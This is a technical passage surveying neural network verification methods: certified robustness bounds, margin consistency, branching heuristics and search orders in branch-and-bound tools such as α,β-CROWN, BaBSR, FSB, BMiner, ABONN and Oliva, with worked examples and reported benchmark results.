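### Comparing and combining the two methods

Weng and colleagues compared several certified distances on networks for MNIST digits, allowing each pixel to change independently. The averages below cover 100 test images, each paired with a random wrong class:

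| Method | 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 3 layers of 1,024 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Margin divided by product of layer constants | 0.0026 | 0.00007 |
| Margin divided by local slope bound (Fast-Lip) | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| Largest radius with positive p̂ (Fast-Lin) | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| Largest radius with positive p̂ (linear program) | 0.034 | 0.024 |

The guarantee from the product of layer constants shrinks fastest as layers are added, becoming almost 40 times smaller with one extra layer. Searching for a radius works best here, but not always. With input changes measured by the sum of their absolute values, Fast-Lip certified an average distance of 5.1 on the two-layer network, compared with 3.9 for Fast-Lin and 4.5 for the linear program.

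A slope bound can also extend a certified radius. If p̂(r) is positive, every input at distance r has a margin of at least p̂(r), so the input must move at least another p̂(r)/L before f can reach zero, and the input distance is at least r + p̂(r)/L. In the five-neuron example, the triangle margin at r = 0.5 is 0.45. With L = 1.1, the bound is 0.5 + 0.409 = 0.909, which is the exact distance. With the loose L of 29.1, the radius grows by only 0.015.

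No such conversion exists for a negative p̂, because there may be no violation. Only an actual counterexample gives an upper limit on the input distance.

### Margin consistency

Both methods give a guarantee for one input at a time. One can also compare margins across inputs to see whether those with larger margins tend to be farther from a violation. Ngnawé and colleagues call a classifier margin-consistent if ranking inputs by logit margin (the highest class score minus the second highest) gives the same order as ranking them by input distance. They prove that a classifier is margin-consistent if and only if, for every radius ε, some margin cutoff separates the fragile inputs, which a change of size ε can break, from the rest.

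A Lipschitz constant doesn't ensure that an image with a larger output margin is farther from a violation. With L = 1, one image could have a margin of 0.9 and an input distance of 1 to the nearest violation, while another has a margin of 0.5 and a distance of 2. Both images satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

To measure how close real classifiers come, they used the Kendall rank correlation, τ. It is the share of input pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.75 means that the rankings agree on 87.5% of pairs. For the attack-resistant classifiers they tested, the correlations were:

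| Images | Allowed change | Classifiers | Kendall τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Each pixel value separately | 19 | 0.68–0.82 for 17, 0.43 and 0.28 for the others |
| CIFAR-100 | Each pixel value separately | 13 | 0.74–0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length | 10 | 0.66–0.80 |
| ImageNet (1,000 images) | Each pixel value separately | 5 | 0.63–0.78 |

The correlations make the margin useful as a warning sign. Ngnawé and colleagues set a margin cutoff that caught 95% of the CIFAR images an attack could break with changes of up to 8/255. On the 30 CIFAR classifiers with stronger correlations, this cutoff also flagged 12 to 33% of the images that the attack couldn't break. On the two with weak correlations, it was almost useless because it flagged about 83% of such images.

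Low robustness doesn't explain the two failures. The classifier with a τ of 0.43 had the highest ordinary accuracy of the 19 and resisted attacks on 64% of images, more than most of the others. Both classifiers were trained with methods that try to increase input distances directly, but two cases are too few to show that this was the cause. Their internal features did contain at least some information about input distance. A small additional network, trained on these features for 5,000 images with estimated distances, produced scores that raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one classifier and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other.

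Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to a different label. In the classifiers they examined, distances between internal features correlated with both input distances and margins, which supports this explanation but doesn't establish it.

The input distances in all these comparisons are estimates from an attack, so they can be too large. As a check, the researchers compared the share of correctly classified images whose estimated distance exceeded 8/255 with the share that withstood a standard set of attacks. The two shares differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. Both shares depend on attacks, and the study covers only ordinary test images.

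Later papers have used these ideas, but no independent retest of margin consistency seems to have appeared. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) cites the study for its definition of input distance and presents that definition alongside the Lipschitz guarantee. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the logit margin as a common score for choosing which training images to attack.

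The study also doesn't show that p̂ ranks inputs well, because it never uses a verifier, and slack can differ between inputs. In the five-neuron example, f is 1 at both x = 0 and x = −½, and their input distances to a violation are 0.909 and 1.409. But on regions of radius 0.25, the triangle margin is 0.725 around 0 and −0.25 around −½, where the copies of ReLU(x + ½) are unstable. The certified radii are also in the wrong order, at 0.59 around 0 and 0.2 around −½.

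## How the margin changes when a problem is split

When the verifier margin p̂ is too low to prove a property, branch and bound splits the problem and runs the verifier again on each part. The true margin of a part is never lower than that of the whole. The verifier margin usually rises too, often by much more than the true margin, because a split also removes slack. How much it rises depends on which neuron the tool splits and how fully the verifier uses the new information.

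### What a split removes

A ReLU's graph bends only at zero, so splitting on the sign of its input z leaves a straight line in each subproblem, y = z in one and y = 0 in the other. The verifier can use these lines exactly, so the neuron's largest gap falls from −ul/(u − l) to zero in both subproblems. Lu and Kumar point out that the split also changes the ranges of neurons in later layers, and therefore the error from relaxing them.

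The five-neuron example shows how much each effect contributes. Its triangle margin on the whole region is −3.525, and splitting ReLU(x) divides the region at x = 0. A verifier can use this split to a greater or lesser extent:

| What the verifier takes into account | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the split) | −3.525 | −3.525 |
| ReLU(x) equals 0 on the left and x on the right | −3.25 | −2.7 |
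| Also, x is at most 0 on the left and at least 0 on the right | −3.25 | −2.5 |
| Also, the other four neurons have narrower ranges | −1.5 | −0.55 |

Most of the gain comes from the last row, because the new ranges stabilize two of the other four neurons on each side.

One-line methods need extra work for the third row. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that these methods bound each neuron separately and can't pass on the constraint from a split, so a split may not tighten the bound. β-CROWN solves this with a penalty term. On the right half x is never negative, so subtracting βx from a lower bound on f leaves a valid lower bound for any β ≥ 0. If the positively weighted copies of ReLU(x + ½) and ReLU(x − ½) have lower slopes of 1 and 0, the bound is 0.4x − 2.5. Its minimum for x between −1 and 1 is −2.9, but with β = 0.4 the bound becomes −2.5 everywhere.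 The verifier adjusts β together with the slopes.

In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of bounding method matters during a search. They used three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 images and a limit of one hour per problem. Between 53% and 84% of the problems timed out with simple one-line bounds, compared with 3% to 20% with an iterative solver for the triangle relaxation. The solver's bounds are tighter to begin with, but De Palma and colleagues also credit its ability to start each subproblem from its parent's solution, which makes better use of the split.

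Computing new ranges, as in the last row of the table, is slow. After a split in the first layer, a medium-sized convolutional network can need thousands of new bounds. De Palma and colleagues compared recomputing the ranges after every split with computing them only once, at the start. On the smallest network, recomputing reduced the average number of subproblems from 97,219 to 56,824 but raised the average time from 329 to 385 seconds. Computing the ranges once was also faster on the other two networks, so a tool may accept a smaller gain from each split to save time overall.

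### When the margin cannot fall

Let Ω be the verifier's enclosure before a split and Ω′ its enclosure for one of the subproblems. If Ω′ lies inside Ω, every value that f takes on Ω′ is also a value that it takes on Ω. The new minimum therefore can't be lower:

p̂′ = min of f over Ω′ ≥ min of f over Ω = p̂.

The triangle program satisfies this condition as long as no neuron's range widens, which a tool can ensure by keeping the tighter of the old and new limits. If a range shrinks from [l, u] to [l′, u′] and the neuron is still unstable, the new triangle has corners at (l′, 0), (0, 0) and (u′, u′), which all lie in the old triangle. The old triangle is convex, so it contains the whole new one. For the neuron that the tool splits, the exact lines y = 0 and y = z run along two edges of the old triangle. Any values that satisfy the constraints after the split therefore also satisfy the constraints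 from before it. Ren and colleagues cite Planet, which uses the triangle relaxation, as a verifier whose margin never falls after a split.

With one-line relaxations, if a neuron's lower slope stays the same as its range narrows, its enclosure can only shrink, because the lower line doesn't move and the upper line moves down.

Akinwande and colleagues prove a similar result for other nonlinear functions. They verify systems in which a neural network steers a moving object, and they enclose each equation of motion between two flat surfaces. The slopes of each surface can be chosen freely, but its height must keep it on the correct side of the function's bounds at a set of grid points. Splitting the region in two leaves fewer grid points in each half, so if the slopes stay the same, the surfaces can only move closer to the function.

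### How a new slope can lower the margin

DeepPoly and CROWN choose their slopes again by the area rule whenever a range changes, so a lower slope can switch between 0 (for u < −l) and 1 (for u > −l). For example, the property ReLU(x) + 0.5 > 0 always holds. For x between −1 and 0.9, the rule selects slope 0, which gives the lower bound ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and a p̂ of 0.5, which is exact.

A split on another neuron, such as ReLU(x + 0.8), can exclude all inputs below −0.8. On the remaining range from −0.8 to 0.9, u is larger than −l, so the rule selects slope 1. The lower bound becomes ReLU(x) ≥ x, which can be as low as −0.8, and p̂ falls to −0.3, so DeepPoly can no longer prove on the smaller region what it proved on the larger one. The new slope leaves a smaller area between the two lines (0.68 instead of 0.765), but the enclosure now includes the point (−0.8, −0.8).

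Using both ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and ReLU(x) ≥ x restores the margin of 0.5 in this case. Using both bounds for every neuron gives the triangle program again, which is slower to solve. A tool can also reuse the parent's margin, since a lower bound for the whole region is valid for every part of it. If it reports the higher of the parent's and the child's margins, the reported margin never falls, although the split still doesn't improve it on that side.

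Ren and colleagues note that α-CROWN's margin can fall too, because the slopes it finds for a subproblem may produce an enclosure that extends beyond the parent's.

### How often the margin falls in practice

To find out how common such drops are, Ren and colleagues recorded the search trees that α,β-CROWN built for 500 problems, 100 on each of five networks. They call a path through a tree monotone if p̂ never falls from one subproblem to the next.

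| Network | Monotone paths | Monotone parent–child pairs | Drops recovered at the next split |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 98.1% | 99.8% | 69.1% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 neurons | 72.3% | 96.6% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 97.4% | 99.7% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 98.3% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The last column gives the share of drops after which p̂ rose above its pre-drop value at the next subproblem on the path. Nearly all drops on the CIFAR-10 networks were this brief, while between a quarter and a third of those on the MNIST networks lasted longer.

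The four-layer MNIST network has far fewer monotone paths than the others, although only 3.4% of its pairs show a drop. A single drop makes a path non-monotone, and a drop near the root affects every path below it. Even if drops occurred independently at that rate, a path with ten splits would avoid them only 71% of the time.

These figures cover one verifier and include the number of drops but not their size. They support the expectation that p̂ rises along a path, but they don't help in choosing between two siblings.

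### Predicting where a path turns positive

If p̂ nearly always rises along a path, branch and bound only has to find the depth at which p̂ first becomes positive, without checking every subproblem on the path. Ordinary tools find this depth by adding one split at a time and running the verifier after each. BMiner, Ren and colleagues' method, adds several splits at once and skips the subproblems in between.

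The simpler version of BMiner takes steps of increasing size, adding 1, 2, 4 and then 8 splits until p̂ is positive. It then uses bisection between the last negative and the first positive result. The more advanced version uses the size of p̂ as well as its sign. Let p̂* be the margin of the original problem and p̂ the margin after t splits. A straight line through these two values reaches zero at a depth of

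t · p̂* / (p̂* − p̂).

BMiner rounds this up to a whole number, capped at the total number of ReLUs, and runs the verifier at that number. If the margin is still negative, it makes a new prediction from the new margin.

Suppose the original margin is −6 and the margin after four splits is −4. The predicted depth is then 4 · (−6)/(−2) = 12. If the verifier returns −1 at depth 12, the next prediction is 12 · (−6)/(−5) = 14.4, which rounds up to 15. If the verifier returns 1 at depth 15, BMiner uses the same formula to look for a positive margin at a smaller depth, which gives 13. If the margin at depth 13 is negative, only depth 14 remains to be checked. In total, BMiner runs the verifier at four depths (12, 15, 13 and 14) instead of at every depth from 5 onward.

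The path covers only one side of each split, so BMiner adds the opposite sides to its list of open subproblems. A poor prediction can therefore waste time but can't produce a false proof. The formula gives a negative or undefined depth if p̂ has not risen above its original value. BMiner skips a subproblem where the margin has dropped and uses the next one.

The prediction also assumes that each split improves the bound by about the same amount. De Palma and colleagues observe that splits tend to improve the bound less as the tree gets deeper, so a linear extrapolation would underestimate the depth needed. Skipping ahead also means choosing several neurons at once. BMiner takes the highest-ranked neurons from a single round of scoring, whereas ordinary branch and bound can update the scores after every split.

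The version that uses the formula took 17% to 18% less time on average than α,β-CROWN on four of the networks, and 29% less on the two-layer MNIST network. Its largest reduction on a single problem was 44.7%. In the worst case it was 16.7% slower, which Ren and colleagues attribute to predictions that went too deep and forced it to backtrack. The simpler version reduced the time by only about 4% on average. Within 1,000 seconds per problem, the version with the formula proved 373 properties and found 12 violations, while α,β-CROWN proved 364 and found 7. Oliva, which specializes in finding counterexamples, proved fewer properties but found more violations.

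The savings come mainly from long paths, so BMiner saves little on a tree with few of them. In one problem, it needed an average of 6.3 verifier runs on paths with 16 to 40 splits, while the simpler version needed 11.2. On paths with at most seven splits it needed 7.1, so checking every depth would have been about as fast. Ren and colleagues also compared the time per path with that of a step-by-step search. On the deep and wide CIFAR-10 networks, the median ratio was about 1.0 for both monotone and non-monotone paths, so BMiner saved almost no time on a typical path, though some monotone paths were more than five times faster. Occasional drops in p̂ do little harm to the method.

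### Estimating the gain from a split

BMiner reduces the number of verifier runs along a path, but the length of the path depends on which neurons the tool splits. The most thorough approach, strong branching, tries every unstable neuron, computes p̂ for both halves, and keeps the split with the best result. With 3,000 unstable neurons, choosing a single split takes 6,000 verifier runs, so practical tools instead estimate how much each split would improve p̂.

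The best-known estimate comes from Bunel and colleagues, whose method BaBSR scores all the neurons in one backward pass through the network. It starts from the parallel-line relaxation, in which both lines have slope r = u/(u − l). Let b be the neuron's bias and c the coefficient linking its output to f. Let E be the error that the neuron's upper line subtracts from the margin, which is |c| times −ul/(u − l) if c is negative and zero otherwise. The estimated changes in the margin are

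E − r·c·b if the neuron outputs zero, and E + (1 − r)·c·b if it passes its input through.

BaBSR takes the smaller of the two changes, ignores its sign, and splits the neuron with the highest result.

A more accurate formula would replace b with the neuron's whole input z, which is the bias plus a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Using z would require a separate backward pass for each half of each candidate split. Bunel and colleagues found that the terms they keep generally outweigh the ones they drop when the weights within each layer have similar magnitudes. They also warn that the scores are unreliable when they are all close to zero, and that splitting neurons in very sparse convolutional layers often improves the bound only slightly.

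The five-neuron example shows how the estimate can differ from the real gain. The table compares the BaBSR scores with the triangle margins after each split, assuming the verifier recomputes all the ranges. The two copies of a neuron produce the same split but have different scores. The last column uses a measure from Lu and Kumar, which averages how far the two halves move from the parent's margin toward zero. It is 0 if neither half improves and 1 if the verifier proves the property on both.

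| Neuron | BaBSR score | Triangle margins of the halves | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + ½) | 3.75 and 2.5 | 1 and −1.07 | 0.85 |
| ReLU(x) | 0.55 | −1.5 and −0.55 | 0.71 |
| ReLU(x − ½) | 1.5 and 1.0 | −2.52 and −0.1 | 0.63 |

BaBSR chooses the best split partly by accident. The score of 3.75 belongs to the positively weighted copy of ReLU(x + ½), whose smaller estimated change is −3.75, a loss. BaBSR also ranks ReLU(x) last, although splitting it is better than splitting ReLU(x − ½). The score for ReLU(x) reflects only that neuron's error of 0.55 and leaves out the four neurons that the split stabilizes, two on each side.

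Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network, which takes the network under verification as its input, to choose splits by imitating strong branching. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average number of splits from BaBSR's 579 to 286 on easy problems and from 1,405 to 583 on medium ones. Lu and Kumar also found that a few poor splits early in a search can greatly increase the total. The new subproblems tend to resemble their parent, so a rule that chooses badly once is likely to choose badly again on both.

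### Testing a shortlist

Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), which De Palma and colleagues introduced, first uses a modified BaBSR score and the error term E to pick up to two neurons from each layer. For each of these, it computes the margins of both halves of the split with fast one-line methods. It then splits the neuron whose worse half has the highest margin. A network with five hidden layers therefore needs at most 20 fast bounds per decision, regardless of how many neurons each layer has.

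De Palma and colleagues compared FSB with BaBSR and with a retrained version of Lu and Kumar's network, using the same solver for the margins in every case. The table gives the average number of subproblems and the average time:

| CIFAR-10 network | BaBSR | Learned imitation | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 146,700 (823 s) | 92,904 (634 s) | 85,434 (546 s) |
| Wide | 67,496 (524 s) | 25,337 (275 s) | 20,324 (247 s) |
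| Deep | 15,443 (234 s) | 3,959 (88 s) | 1,702 (32 s) |

Both this comparison and Lu and Kumar's probably overstate BaBSR's disadvantage. Lu and Kumar chose the size of each input region by how long BaBSR took to solve the problem, so the test set may contain unusually many cases where BaBSR chose splits badly. FSB's lead over the learned rule is harder to explain this way.

FSB still uses the fast score to make its shortlist, so it can't choose a good neuron that the score has ranked too low. It also tests the shortlisted neurons with a looser method than the one that computes the final margin. A split may remove error that the tighter method would have avoided anyway, in which case the final margin improves less than the margin in the test.

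In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the score itself. They save the linear bounds that the verifier has already computed for each neuron's input. To estimate the effect of a split, they substitute these bounds to go straight to the network's input, without another pass through the earlier layers. The estimate therefore includes the part of z that BaBSR leaves out.

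*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead measures each neuron's error at the spurious counterexample. In its example, two equally weighted neurons have inputs that range from −2 to 18 and from −4 to 4. At the counterexample, the inputs are 8 and 0, and the upper lines exceed the ReLU by 1.0 and 2.0. A rule that prefers wide ranges would split the first neuron, although the second causes twice as much error. BaBSR would choose correctly here if both biases were zero, because the largest possible gaps are 1.8 and 2.0. But it would make the same choice if the second input were 4, where the line touches the ReLU and there is no error to remove.

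Li and colleagues report that their score gives smaller search trees and shorter times than established rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The score still measures each neuron's own error at one point. At the triangle program's counterexample in the five-neuron example, the errors are 3.75 for ReLU(x + ½), 0.5 for ReLU(x − ½) and 0.275 for ReLU(x). Ranking by these errors puts the last two neurons in the wrong order, as BaBSR also does.

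### Looking two splits ahead

A split that gains little at first may make later splits more effective, so even an exact value for the next margin can be misleading. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, therefore simulate two successive splits for each candidate. They describe FSB, the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, as the same procedure with only one simulated split. Because looking further ahead takes time, they do it only near the top of the search tree and then return to the usual rule.

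In α,β-CROWN, they take the 15 neurons with the highest BaBSR scores and give each a score of

S₀ + ½ · S⁺S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻ + 1).

Here S₀ measures the immediate improvement in the bounds, and S⁺ and S⁻ measure the improvement from a further split on each side. The fraction favors splits that help both sides. For instance, it is about 0.8 for scores of 9 and 1 but 2.3 for scores of 5 and 5. The version for Marabou, a verifier built around a logic solver, uses the same fraction but counts the neurons that become stable, so its choice of split doesn't depend on p̂.

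The benefit of lookahead varied widely between sets of problems. On 235 problems about patterns of neuron activity, Marabou with BaBSR solved 30 within half an hour, and adding lookahead raised this to 47. On four sets of 500 MNIST problems, lookahead changed the number solved by between −1 and +9. Davis and colleagues tested six image classifiers with α,β-CROWN. Among the true properties that required branch and bound, lookahead solved 413, compared with 411 for FSB, with average speedups of 15% to 24%.

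On easy problems, lookahead can take longer than the search it is meant to shorten. One Marabou problem took 0.22 seconds without it and 2.48 seconds with it. On a harder problem, 7 seconds of lookahead helped reduce the total time from 538 to 66 seconds. The first few decisions seem to matter most. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the average time was 19.1 seconds with FSB, 16.2 with lookahead for only the first round of splits, and 15.1 with lookahead for the first five rounds.

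Simulating a split can also show that another neuron's input is nonnegative in both halves. The input is then nonnegative in the whole problem, so the verifier no longer needs to relax that neuron. Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou, where it reduced the average time on one set of problems from 148 to 115 seconds. They leave it out of α,β-CROWN because a narrower range can cause the verifier to choose new slopes and return a lower margin.

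## Using the margin to decide which subproblem to examine next

Every split replaces one open subproblem with two, so a branch-and-bound tool soon has many to choose from. If the property fails, a good choice can end the search early, because one real counterexample is enough to disprove it. ABONN, Oliva and Olive, three methods from overlapping groups of researchers, choose using a score that combines the verifier margin p̂ with the number of splits so far.

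### The usual order

The ABONN paper (Fukuda et al.) and the Oliva paper (Zhang et al.) describe existing branch and bound tools as handling subproblems first come, first served. This produces a breadth-first search, in which the tool examines the original problem, then both halves, then all the quarters, and so on.

Both groups trace the method to Bunel and colleagues, whose algorithm is more general. It stores each subproblem with its lower bound and uses a function named "pick_out" to choose the next one, without specifying an order. Lu and Kumar restate the algorithm in the same form. The algorithm also tracks the lowest bound among the open subproblems, so always picking the subproblem with that bound would fit it at least as well as a queue does.

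The papers on ABONN and Oliva also say that α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound, but they don't specify the order in which it examines subproblems. Order matters less for a tool that bounds many subproblems at once. If 150 subproblems are open and a batch can hold 200, such a tool would process them all together. A method that beats breadth-first search therefore doesn't necessarily improve on the order that leading tools use.

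### The suspiciousness score

The score applies to a subproblem whose p̂ is negative and whose proposed counterexample is spurious. Fukuda and colleagues call it "counterexample potentiality", and Zhang and colleagues call it suspiciousness:

s = λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p̂/p̂_min.

Here depth is the number of splits that led to the subproblem, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and p̂_min is the lowest verifier margin. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and all three methods use ½ by default. Since p̂ and p̂_min are both negative, the second fraction is positive and grows as p̂ becomes more negative. A subproblem with a positive p̂ gets a score of −∞, because it can't contain a counterexample. One with a real counterexample gets +∞, which ends the search.

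The papers on ABONN and Oliva don't define p̂_min precisely. It probably means the lowest margin found so far, which is usually the original problem's margin.

The depth term is included because every split removes some relaxation error, so a negative p̂ is more likely to indicate a real violation after many splits than after few. The other term relies on the assumed correlation between p̂ and the true margin m*.

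The two terms often conflict. Because p̂ rises along almost every path, deeper subproblems tend to have higher margins, so the depth term favors going deeper while the p̂ term favors returning to a shallower subproblem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their work on Olive that two subproblems are hard to compare when one is deeper and the other has the lower p̂. The weight λ is meant to settle such cases.

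On large networks, however, the depth term is tiny. The widest CIFAR-10 network in these experiments has 6,244 ReLUs, so 20 more splits add only 0.0032 to depth/K. With λ = ½, they change the score only as much as a difference in p̂ of 0.32% of p̂_min, or about 0.01 if p̂_min is −3. The default score therefore orders subproblems almost entirely by p̂, and depth matters only when two margins are nearly equal. For 20 splits to affect the score as much as a difference of half of p̂_min, λ would have to be about 0.994. Dividing by the greatest depth reached so far, instead of by K, would put the two terms on a similar scale.

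### How the three methods use it

The greedy version of Oliva always splits the open subproblem with the highest score. To find it quickly, the algorithm stores the higher of the two children's values for each subproblem it has already split, so the original problem's value is the highest score in the tree. The search starts there and repeatedly moves to the child with the higher value until it reaches a subproblem without children. It then splits that subproblem, runs the verifier on both halves, and updates the stored values on the way back up.

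If the score is misleading, a greedy search can spend a long time in the wrong branch. ABONN reduces this risk with Monte Carlo tree search, which gives a bonus to branches that it has explored less. At each fork, it picks the child with the highest value of

s + c · √(2 ln n / n_child),

where n is the number of subproblems generated so far in the parent's part of the tree, n_child is the number in the child's part, and c is 0.2. This rule is known as UCB1. Suppose that the parent's part contains 101 subproblems, with 80 under one child and 20 under the other. The bonuses are then 0.068 and 0.136, so the less explored branch wins if its best score is less than 0.068 below the other's.

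The second version of Oliva uses simulated annealing, an optimization method that makes many random choices at first and fewer later. If the scores of the two children at a fork differ by d, it picks one of them at random with probability exp(−d/T), where T is called the temperature, and otherwise takes the one with the higher score. T starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% at every step. For d = 0.1, the search initially takes the lower-scoring child about 45% of the time. This falls to 24% after 200 steps and 0.2% after 400.

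Olive does incremental verification, which means verifying an altered network with the help of the original network's search tree. The alteration might be pruning, which sets some weights to zero, or quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. An earlier method, Ivan, starts with the old tree's leaves, the subproblems at the ends of its branches, on the assumption that problems that needed splitting before will need splitting again.

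Olive adds a search order to this method. The greedy version searches depth first and breaks ties with p̂. The balanced version starts with a few of the old leaves and adds more as the search proceeds, up to about 12 after it has explored 100 subproblems. It chooses among them with UCB1 and the weighted score, and searches below each one as ABONN does.

### Why order cannot help when the property holds

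To prove a property, a tool must obtain a positive p̂ for every open subproblem. Suppose p̂ and the choice of the next neuron to split depend only on the sign constraints that define the subproblem. The tool then splits each subproblem on the same neuron, into the same two halves with the same margins, so every search order produces the same tree. If that tree has 100 leaves, the proof takes 99 splits and 199 verifier runs.

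This also limits the harm a bad order can do. Zhang and colleagues point out that choosing a subproblem takes very little time compared with running the verifier, so a guided search should be about as fast as an unguided one when the property is true.

The argument fails if the choice of neuron depends on earlier parts of the search. Lu and Kumar's learned branching rule has an online version that keeps adjusting while it solves a problem. With such a rule, visiting subproblems in a different order could lead to different splits and a smaller or larger tree.

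Fukuda and colleagues unexpectedly found that ABONN was faster than breadth-first search on one CIFAR-10 network even for properties that held. They suggest that its search order improved the branching rule's choices, but leave the question to future work. They define this rule as a function of the neurons already split on the path, so its choices should not depend on the search order. Some other difference between the two programs may be responsible for the speedup.

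If the property fails, the order in which a search examines subproblems can greatly affect how many verifier runs it needs. Suppose the first real counterexample appears after ten splits. A breadth-first search may have to examine 1,023 shallower subproblems first. A search that always follows the branch leading to the counterexample needs only 21 verifier runs, one for the original problem and two for each split.

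### Experimental results

The researchers tested ABONN on 552 robustness problems and Oliva on 690, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Each set covered two networks for MNIST digits and three for CIFAR-10 photographs. The breadth-first baseline used the same verifier and branching rule as the new methods. The table gives the number of problems solved:

| Experiment | Problems | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | New method |
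|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN, MNIST | 216 | 154 | 139 | 149 |
| ABONN, CIFAR-10 | 336 | 76 | 110 | 248 |
| Oliva, MNIST | 178 | 161 | 131 | 162 (greedy), 152 (annealing) |
| Oliva, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 115 | 176 | 377 (greedy), 358 (annealing) |

The new methods solved about as many problems on MNIST as breadth-first search or slightly fewer, but more than three times as many on CIFAR-10.

To avoid trivial problems, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the size of the input region for each image until the baseline needed at least one split. More than half of the baseline's search trees contained between 50 and 1,000 subproblems. If no branch closes early, a breadth-first search through 1,000 subproblems gets only about nine splits deep.

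Both versions of Oliva had a median speedup of about 2.2 over the baseline. The mean was above 7 because a few problems had very large speedups. Speedups ranged from 0.02, meaning Oliva was about 50 times slower, to 81. The medians for the two MNIST networks were between 1.04 and 1.17, so there was almost no gain on a typical problem. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the medians ranged from 2.3 to 7.0.

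Zhang and colleagues separated the problems by outcome and found that the gains came from violated properties. On two of the CIFAR-10 networks, greedy Oliva's median speedups for these were roughly 2.5x and 3x. For properties that held, Oliva and the baseline took similar times, as expected if both build identical trees. If so, the large slowdowns must also come from violated properties, where breadth-first search may have found a counterexample early.

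Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 problems, using 15 altered versions of five networks. Both variants of Olive had higher average speedups than Ivan on 14 of the 15, and again the advantage came from problems where the property was violated. After pruning 0.1% of the weights in the smallest CIFAR-10 network, Ivan was 1.74 times as fast as verifying from scratch, greedy Olive 2.56 times and balanced Olive 2.58 times. The largest gap was on an MNIST network with 12% of its weights removed, where Ivan's average speedup was 2.3 times and Olive's was about 35 times.

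Ivan did best on a different measure. Across the 15 networks, it solved 105 problems that the search from scratch had not solved within the time limit, compared with 78 for greedy Olive and 85 for the balanced version. Reusing the old tree also requires the two networks to be similar. When the researchers pruned 7% of the weights in two of the CIFAR-10 networks, all three methods were 7 to 15 times slower than starting from scratch. The old tree caused this slowdown, not the order in which subproblems were examined, because Ivan slowed down as much as Olive.

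### The 2026 comparison with α,β-CROWN

Ren and colleagues included Oliva in their tests of BMiner on 500 problems:

| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 328 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 371 |

Oliva found six times as many violations as α,β-CROWN but proved 80 fewer properties. The order in which Oliva examines subproblems is unlikely to explain the missing proofs. A more plausible cause is that Oliva solves linear programs, while α,β-CROWN uses a faster bounding method.

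The order in which subproblems are examined may explain some of the 37 additional violations, but the two tools also differ in how they look for counterexamples. Oliva's linear program returns a specific input to check at every subproblem, while an optimized linear bound may not. The basic algorithm, as Ren and colleagues present it, also has no step for testing proposed counterexamples early, and reports a violation only when the signs of all the ReLUs are fixed and p̂ is still negative.

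Ren and colleagues also don't say whether α,β-CROWN ran an attack before its search. An attack could have found many violations without branch and bound. For the original Oliva experiments, Zhang and colleagues say only that they ran α,β-CROWN with its "default branch-and-bound settings", though they mention an initial random attack for another tool, NeuralSAT. If α,β-CROWN had run a strong attack, it would be surprising for it to find only 7 violations where Oliva found 44, but these problems may be hard to attack. Without knowing whether it ran an attack, we can't conclude from the comparison that Oliva finds violations that an attack would miss.

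The two studies' results also differ on which tool is better overall. Both studies used the same three CIFAR-10 network designs. Oliva solved 74% of the problems in the first study, using its greedy version, and 67% in the second, while α,β-CROWN's share rose from 34% to 75%. The problems were different, so their difficulty may explain part of this rise, but the tool's settings may also have differed. Both studies list machines with eight processor cores and mention no graphics processor, although α,β-CROWN's bounding method benefits greatly from one.

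The share of violated properties also suggests that the problem sets differ. In the first study, greedy Oliva solved 262 more CIFAR-10 problems than breadth-first search. If search order helps only with violated properties, most of these 262 problems must have involved violations. In the 2026 study, Oliva found 27 violations among 300 CIFAR-10 problems. Either the first set had a far larger share of violated properties, or Oliva also proved properties that breadth-first search could not prove in time, which search order alone shouldn't make possible.

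### How much of the gain comes from the margin?

A speedup over breadth-first search could come from the information in p̂ or from the search no longer having to finish each level before starting the next.

Varying λ helps to separate the effects of p̂ and depth. At λ = 1 the score depends only on depth, so the two children of a split have equal scores. Because Zhang and colleagues break ties at random, greedy Oliva then becomes a depth-first search that chooses randomly between siblings. They tested values of λ from 0 to 1 on 25 problems for the widest CIFAR-10 network. The average speedup over breadth-first search stayed between 3.39 and 4.69 and was highest at λ = ½.

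Even without p̂, the search was at least 3.39 times as fast as the baseline, and adding p̂ sped it up by a further factor of at most 1.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both terms guide the search effectively. The results are also consistent with a simpler explanation, in which most of the speedup comes from abandoning breadth-first search and p̂ adds little.

The rise between λ = 0 and λ = ½ is also hard to interpret. With 6,244 ReLUs, the two settings rank subproblems almost identically, except when the subproblems' margins are nearly equal. The difference in speed must come from these near-ties or from chance, which is a real possibility with only 25 problems.

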